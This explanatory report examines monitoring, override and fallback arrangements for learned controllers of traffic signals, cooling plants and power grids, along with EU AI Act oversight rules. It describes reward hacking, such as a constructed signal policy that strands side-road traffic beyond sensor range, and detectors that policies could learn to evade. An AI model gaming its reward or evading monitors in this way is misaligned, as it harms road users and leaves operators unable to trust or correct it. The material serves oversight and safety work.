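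Sensors at the sites drifted gradually, then jumped when somebody recalibrated them. If a model had learned to correct for a drift of 2°F, that correction would be wrong after the jump. Daily retraining might take a while to remove it, because one day adds only about 3 per cent to a month's data. Chillers also lose efficiency over months or years as minerals and dirt build up, and recover it as soon as somebody cleans them. Some sensors froze, gave physically impossible readings or used different units from the limits their readings were checked against. Automatic checks caught many of these faults, but the team found some only by watching BCOOLER closely or after it had lost control of the plant.

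The conventional controller ran the plant by default, and BCOOLER's settings took effect only after an operator turned a switch. Control returned automatically to the conventional controller if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or produced no action. The researchers and Trane, the building-control provider, could each also end AI control if a recommendation made them uncomfortable. After a manual shutdown, Trane had to turn the switch again before BCOOLER could resume.

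### Whether Google's system counts as reinforcement learning

Google's 2016 and 2018 posts don't use the term reinforcement learning, but journalists did. *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) compares the method with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* also describes it as reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues later wrote that BCOOLER's core algorithm was similar to the one in Google's data centres.

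In his survey, Rawat counts the Trane trial as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning but excludes Google's data centres unless a public primary source shows that they used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control. This is not entirely consistent, since he also says that the Trane work builds on earlier reinforcement learning for cooling those same data centres.

Model-predictive control and reinforcement learning overlap. Like the predictive controller tested on signals in Chattanooga, BCOOLER uses a model to choose its actions, looking 15 minutes ahead. It counts as reinforcement learning because it also experiments and uses the results of each day's decisions to improve the next day's. Gamble and Gao describe performance improving as data accumulated but do not mention deliberate experiments. People use the labels loosely, as in a separate Google project where Lazic and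 Boutilier (2018) call their controller a reinforcement learning agent in a paper titled *Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control*. That controller learned to regulate a server floor after a few hours of exploration.

Luo and colleagues' remark deserves some weight because their team came from DeepMind and Google and built directly on the earlier system. But the word "similar" does not establish whether the data-centre controller explored, so Google's system is best treated as probably reinforcement learning and the Trane trial as a clear case. The label matters less for specification gaming, because a controller that picks the settings with the lowest predicted PUE has the same incentive to warm the server room whether or not it counts as reinforcement learning. However, a controller that experiments is more likely to discover that warming the room lowers PUE.

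## Monitoring a running controller and taking back control

A controller that passed its tests can still start to game its reward after it goes live, particularly if it keeps learning, and the operator can't detect this from the reward alone. The operator therefore needs to measure things the reward leaves out, decide in advance when to act on those measurements, and keep a fallback controller ready. Official guidance recommends most of this, and European law will require some of it from December 2027, but neither sets the thresholds for acting.

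### What to record

The reward is still worth recording, because a sudden drop usually means that something has broken. The other records should show what the reward and the controller's own sensors miss:

| Record | What it can reveal | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Longest wait on each approach | A stranded driver whom the average hides | Cameras, signal log |
| Pedestrian delay | Shorter trips for drivers at pedestrians' expense | Time from button press to green |
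| Queues beyond the sensors | Traffic held out of view | Travel times from navigation companies, staff counts |
| Time spent close to a limit | A policy that stays just inside the rules | Grid or plant log |
| Corrections by the safety layer | A policy that depends on the layer | The layer's own log |
| Complaints | Harm that nobody thought to measure | Phone line, council office |

In 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computer systems that run physical equipment. The document recommends logging the inputs and outputs of every AI component under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines. Without a distinct identity, an engineer who finds a three-minute red light in the log can't tell whether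 the policy or a colleague set it.

CISA also advises training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors or their own senses. These checks matter most when the controller and its monitor share a sensor, as with the disputed thermometer in the Trane trial.

Complaints are a poor measure of harm. A commuter who meets the same long red light every evening may write to the council, but a visitor probably won't. Complaints may also fall because drivers have started to avoid the junction, as some did in Essenbach.

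### How gaming shows up in the records

In this constructed example, a city retrains a signal every month, and the reward is the negative of the queue length that the sensors measure. The side-road sensor covers only seven cars. A safety layer forces a green once side-road traffic has waited 180 seconds.

| Period | Measured queue, all roads | Real queue, counted from video | Longest side-road wait | Forced greens per day |
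|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old controller | 14 | 14 | 100 s | – |
| Month 1 | 12 | 12 | 95 s | 0 |
| Month 2 | 11 | 12 | 140 s | 0 |
| Month 3 | 10 | 14 | 180 s | 25 |
| Month 4 | 9 | 18 | 180 s | 160 |

The reward rises every month, from −12 to −9, while the real queue grows by half. The extra cars are on the side road, beyond the sensor's range. The longest wait is the first clear warning, in month 2, but the safety layer caps it at 180 seconds. After that, the number of forced greens shows that the problem is still getting worse.

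A policy that no longer learns may show no such trend, because if it games its reward, it may have done so since the first day. The operator therefore has to compare it with the old controller, ideally by alternating between the two.

Records that suggest gaming can have other causes. If the reward and the outside measures worsen together, a change in traffic or a broken detector is more likely than gaming. Roadworks could lengthen the side-road queue while traffic on the main road thins out, which would raise the reward without any gaming. Running the old controller for a few days during the same roadworks would help to show whether the roadworks or gaming is the cause.

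The measures also vary from day to day, so the operator has to decide how large a change should trigger an alarm. CISA suggests statistical process control in its example of a monitored AI system. This method flags values far outside the normal range. Suppose a city checks five measures a day at each of 50 signals and raises an alarm when one is more than three standard deviations worse than usual. If the measures follow a normal distribution, the city will get about 120 false alarms a year. If one signal a year starts gaming its reward, about 99 per cent of the alarms will be false.

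Waiting for two bad days in a row would reduce false alarms to about one every six years if each day were independent. But bad days come in runs because roadworks and bad weather can last for days, so the improvement would be smaller. CISA advises operators to compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real problems.

### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Outside measures reveal harm only after it has begun. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a weaker policy that people had checked and found acceptable. They took the policies from their experiments with network size. One researcher labelled each policy acceptable or problematic according to its true reward, and they left out the ambiguous ones.

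The detector runs the new policy in simulation. At every tenth step, it calculates how likely each of the two policies would be to take each possible action in that situation. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two sets of probabilities and $M$ is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is

$$\text{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

where $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, used earlier to compare traffic patterns. The result is 0 if the policies behave identically and about 0.69 if they never choose the same action. Suppose a car can only brake or accelerate. If one policy brakes with probability 0.5 and the other with 0.6, the divergence is about 0.005. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, it is about 0.37.

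The detector averages these values over five runs to get a score for the policy. Pan and colleagues also tried the Hellinger distance,

$$H(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \left(\sqrt{P(a)} - \sqrt{Q(a)}\right)^2$$

where $a$ runs over the actions. They used either its average or its range, which is the largest value minus the smallest.

The table shows how often each detector scored a problematic policy higher than an acceptable one, over all possible pairs. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

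| Task and flaw in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Merge, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed in place of travel time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
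| Epidemic, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

The samples are small. The bottleneck task had only three acceptable policies, which gave 27 pairs, and the detector ranked 24 of them correctly. Two more mistakes would have reduced its score to 81 per cent.

The mean Jensen–Shannon detector did little better than chance on the study's clearest case of gaming, in which the reward led a car to park on the slip road. Averaging may be part of the reason. Each run lasts 270 steps, giving 27 comparisons. If a bad policy differs from the trusted one by 0.37 at the two moments when it decides to stop, and by 0.005 at the other 25, its average is about 0.03. A harmless policy that differs by 0.04 throughout, perhaps because it drives slightly faster, scores higher and so looks more suspicious.

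The range would pick out the first of these policies, which fits its better result on that task. But it did about as well as guessing when the reward measured speed only near the merge. Each of the three detectors scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, and an operator would not know beforehand which one to use.

A policy that improves on the trusted fallback controller will also disagree with it, so disagreement alone does not show that the policy is gaming its specification. An operator could still use the fallback controller for comparison and log every decision on which the two disagree. A sudden rise in disagreements at one junction would give engineers a reason to investigate that junction, but not to switch the learned controller off.

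Pan and colleagues also suggest using a detector during training to discourage bad policies, but they warn that training would then push policies to evade it. This is a reason to keep at least one detector out of training, just as some outcomes should be kept out of the reward.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) describes separate detectors for different kinds of reward hacking, including one for tampering with the reward. This detector summarises the reward record in ten numbers, such as the average, the trend and the count of sudden jumps, and feeds them to an isolation forest. This algorithm repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a record as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest.

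The alarm threshold is the 90th percentile of the scores in the training data, so about one ordinary record in ten would exceed it. At a signal checked once a day, that means about three false alarms a month. The detector also uses only the reward record, so it would have little to detect in the constructed example above, where the reward improved smoothly.

Much of the newer work concerns language models. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests RHDA, a system that estimates when during training the hacking began. Over six training runs, its estimates were closer to the true starting point than those of the alternatives. General-purpose AI agents often detected the hacking, but dated it too early because of superficial signs or too late, when the shortcut was already widespread. An operator who regularly retrains a controller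 would also need to know when hacking began, in order to choose a safe earlier version to restore.

Other detectors, called probes, read a network's internal activity. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) builds probes by taking the difference between the network's average activity in two sets of examples, and reports that they make hacking easy to monitor. Probes can also trigger a correction to the network's activity, applied only when their reading passes a threshold.

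*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) used probes in training as well, the situation Pan and colleagues warned about. After training, the probes still flagged nearly all of a fixed set of hacking responses, with few false alarms. But the researchers had supplied those responses, so the test does not show whether the trained models had learned to write new hacking responses that the probes would miss.

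A probe for a traffic policy would need examples of that policy gaming its reward, which designers could produce in simulation with deliberately flawed rewards. A junction may not need a probe, because a signal has only a few phases and anyone with a camera can count the resulting queues. Simple anomaly detection, based for example on how often the system visits each state, may be enough there, although the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that it no longer is for large language models.

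### Who can switch the controller off

CISA recommends setting thresholds for returning to conventional control, for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety limits. It also warns that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice.

Suppose a grid controller acts every five minutes, its monitor averages over 15 minutes, and an operator needs five more minutes to understand an alarm. If the controller makes a bad decision at noon, the alarm sounds at 12:15 and the operator is ready to respond at 12:20. By then the controller may have acted four more times, and in the competition simulator an overloaded line would already have disconnected. Failures this fast need an automatic switch, while slower ones leave time for human judgement. One possible division is:

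| Signal | Who or what acts | How fast | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken limit, lost connection or frozen sensor | Automatic switch | Seconds | A conventional controller that does not use the failed equipment |
| Alarm from an outside measure | Operator on duty | Minutes to hours | The usual conventional controller |
| Gradual worsening or repeated complaints | Manager responsible for the service | Days | An earlier policy or the conventional controller |

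The operator on duty needs to be able to take back control alone. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a compliance guide, argues that staff will not use an override if they have to go through a second team. In Hamm, the city had to wait for somebody to reprogram the signal. CISA advises operators to specify in the vendor contract when they can disable AI features, and to keep that control themselves.

The fallback controller also needs maintenance. If nobody has run it for two years, its timings may be out of date and its detectors broken. Running it one day every two weeks would expose such faults, give staff practice, and provide a fresh comparison with the learned controller.

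Someone should find the cause of the long waits before the learned controller takes over again. If it returns as soon as waits look normal, the two controllers can alternate, with the fallback clearing the queue on the side road and the learned policy letting it build up again.

### Handing over without a jolt

When the fallback controller takes over a junction, it should let the current green and the clearance time finish, then start its own program from that phase. The junction may still be out of step with its neighbours. If they share a 90-second cycle and the junction is 40 seconds out, correcting it by 5 seconds a cycle takes 12 minutes.

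Many conventional controllers in cooling plants respond to accumulated error, which can cause a sudden change when they take over from a learned controller. Suppose such a controller opens a valve by 1 percentage point a minute for every degree the water is above its target, and keeps calculating while the learned controller operates the valve. If the learned controller holds the water 2 degrees above that target for 20 minutes, the idle controller accumulates 40 percentage points of correction and applies them all as soon as it takes over. Engineers prevent this by making the idle controller track the valve's actual position, so that it starts from there.

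On a power grid, switching off the learned controller leaves its last topology in place. Staff take over a topology they did not choose, possibly during the emergency that made them intervene. It is safer to restore the original topology one substation at a time, checking before each step that the grid could withstand another failure, than to reverse everything at once. Sometimes the best choice is to leave the topology unchanged until demand falls in the evening.

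CISA recommends adding these new failure states to existing safety and incident procedures, including instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI.

### Late, mistaken and needless overrides

CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may overlook safety information that the AI misses, misinterpret its outputs, and lose the skills they need to run the equipment by hand. These warnings come from government agencies and are not based on measurements in control rooms, but a simple example shows how little practice staff could get. If five teams share the shifts and the fallback takes over twice a year, each team would face a handover about once every two and a half years.

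The agencies' main advice is to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly because oversight helps staff keep their skills. Human approval can work when a grid operator is choosing among a few proposed switching actions, but anyone asked to approve every decision at a junction like Lemgo's, where the policy chose a phase every second, would soon stop checking. CISA also describes a more realistic approach, which is to require a person's decision at particular points, such as when a safety threshold is reached or another sensor gives a conflicting reading.

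Needless overrides can also do harm. According to CISA, false alarms can cause unnecessary downtime and safety incidents, and they distract operators, which can lead to more mistakes. Staff may also reverse a correct action because it looks unusual, as they could have done with Google's cooling settings during the tornado watch.

Suppose that, compared with the fallback, a learned signal controller normally saves drivers a total of 20 hours a day but adds 100 hours of delay a day when it is gaming its reward. If an alarm has a one-in-ten chance of being right, switching to the fallback for a day avoids an average of 10 hours of delay but gives up an average of 18 hours of savings. Switching reduces expected delay only if the chance is above one in six. If the possible harm is an injury or a blackout, even a small chance can justify switching.

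The operator can often avoid the choice by checking first. If the alarm concerns long waits, watching the side road on camera for ten minutes does almost no harm, but that would be too slow if a power line were overloaded.

### Which controllers European law covers

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it is intended as a safety component in running road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation or automation does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

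A learned traffic signal could fall on either side of that line, since it is meant to shorten queues but also controls moving traffic. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) count AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, but not tools that only analyse traffic flow. The draft also tells readers to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. A supplier might therefore argue that an independent conflict monitor makes its controller exempt, although the draft's traffic-light example suggests otherwise.

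For electricity, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page includes AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution or grid stability. It excludes demand forecasting and a system that warns the control room of a coming outage but leaves the operator to act. The difference between some of these examples is hard to see. None of them is a controller that switches lines or changes generation itself, but such a controller would probably qualify because its failure could endanger people.

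Under the draft, the high-risk rules apply only if a member state has designated the user as a critical entity. The same signal controller could therefore be high-risk in one city but not in another. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the designation requirement a narrow gateway. ERTICO's *TM2.0 calls for sector-specific engagement on AI Act guidelines* reports that traffic-management organisations wrote an open letter asking the EU's AI Office to involve their sector in the guidelines.

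The draft dates from May 2026, before the new definition. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

### What the law will require, and when

The main duties for high-risk infrastructure systems apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it doesn't. Without a significant change, a city that installs a learned signal in early 2027 has until August 2030 to comply, while a private grid company could run its system for longer. A company that retrains its controller would need to check whether the new policy counts as a significant change.

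Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight, and the July amendment left it unchanged. According to the text at activemind.legal, the people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, decide not to use it, override or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

The supplier must either build in oversight measures or tell the operator which ones to put in place. The operator must then assign people with the competence, training and authority to use them, according to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*.

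A safe state is easy to define for a machine that can simply stop. At a junction, turning every light red prevents collisions for a few minutes, but then drivers lose patience and go through. Stopping a power grid causes a blackout, and a data centre overheats without cooling. In each case the stop button has to start a fallback controller, so meeting the law's requirement depends on having a fallback that works.

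### Decisions left to the operator

CISA's guidance is voluntary and leaves each operator to set its own thresholds. Article 14 requires the ability to intervene but does not define how long a side road may wait or how close to its limit a line may run.

Much of the gaming described in earlier sections may also fall outside safety as the Act uses the term. The Commission's draft concerns physical harm to people and damage to property. A signal that keeps a few drivers waiting for three minutes at every red usually causes neither. A controller that makes pedestrians wait longer to save drivers time usually doesn't either, unless people respond by crossing on red.

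A city therefore has to set its own limits on waiting times, for pedestrians as well as drivers, and decide who can enforce them. It could put these limits in the supplier's contract, along with the name of the fallback program and the maximum time allowed to switch to it. Staff could then test the switchover before the signal opens to traffic and after every retraining.
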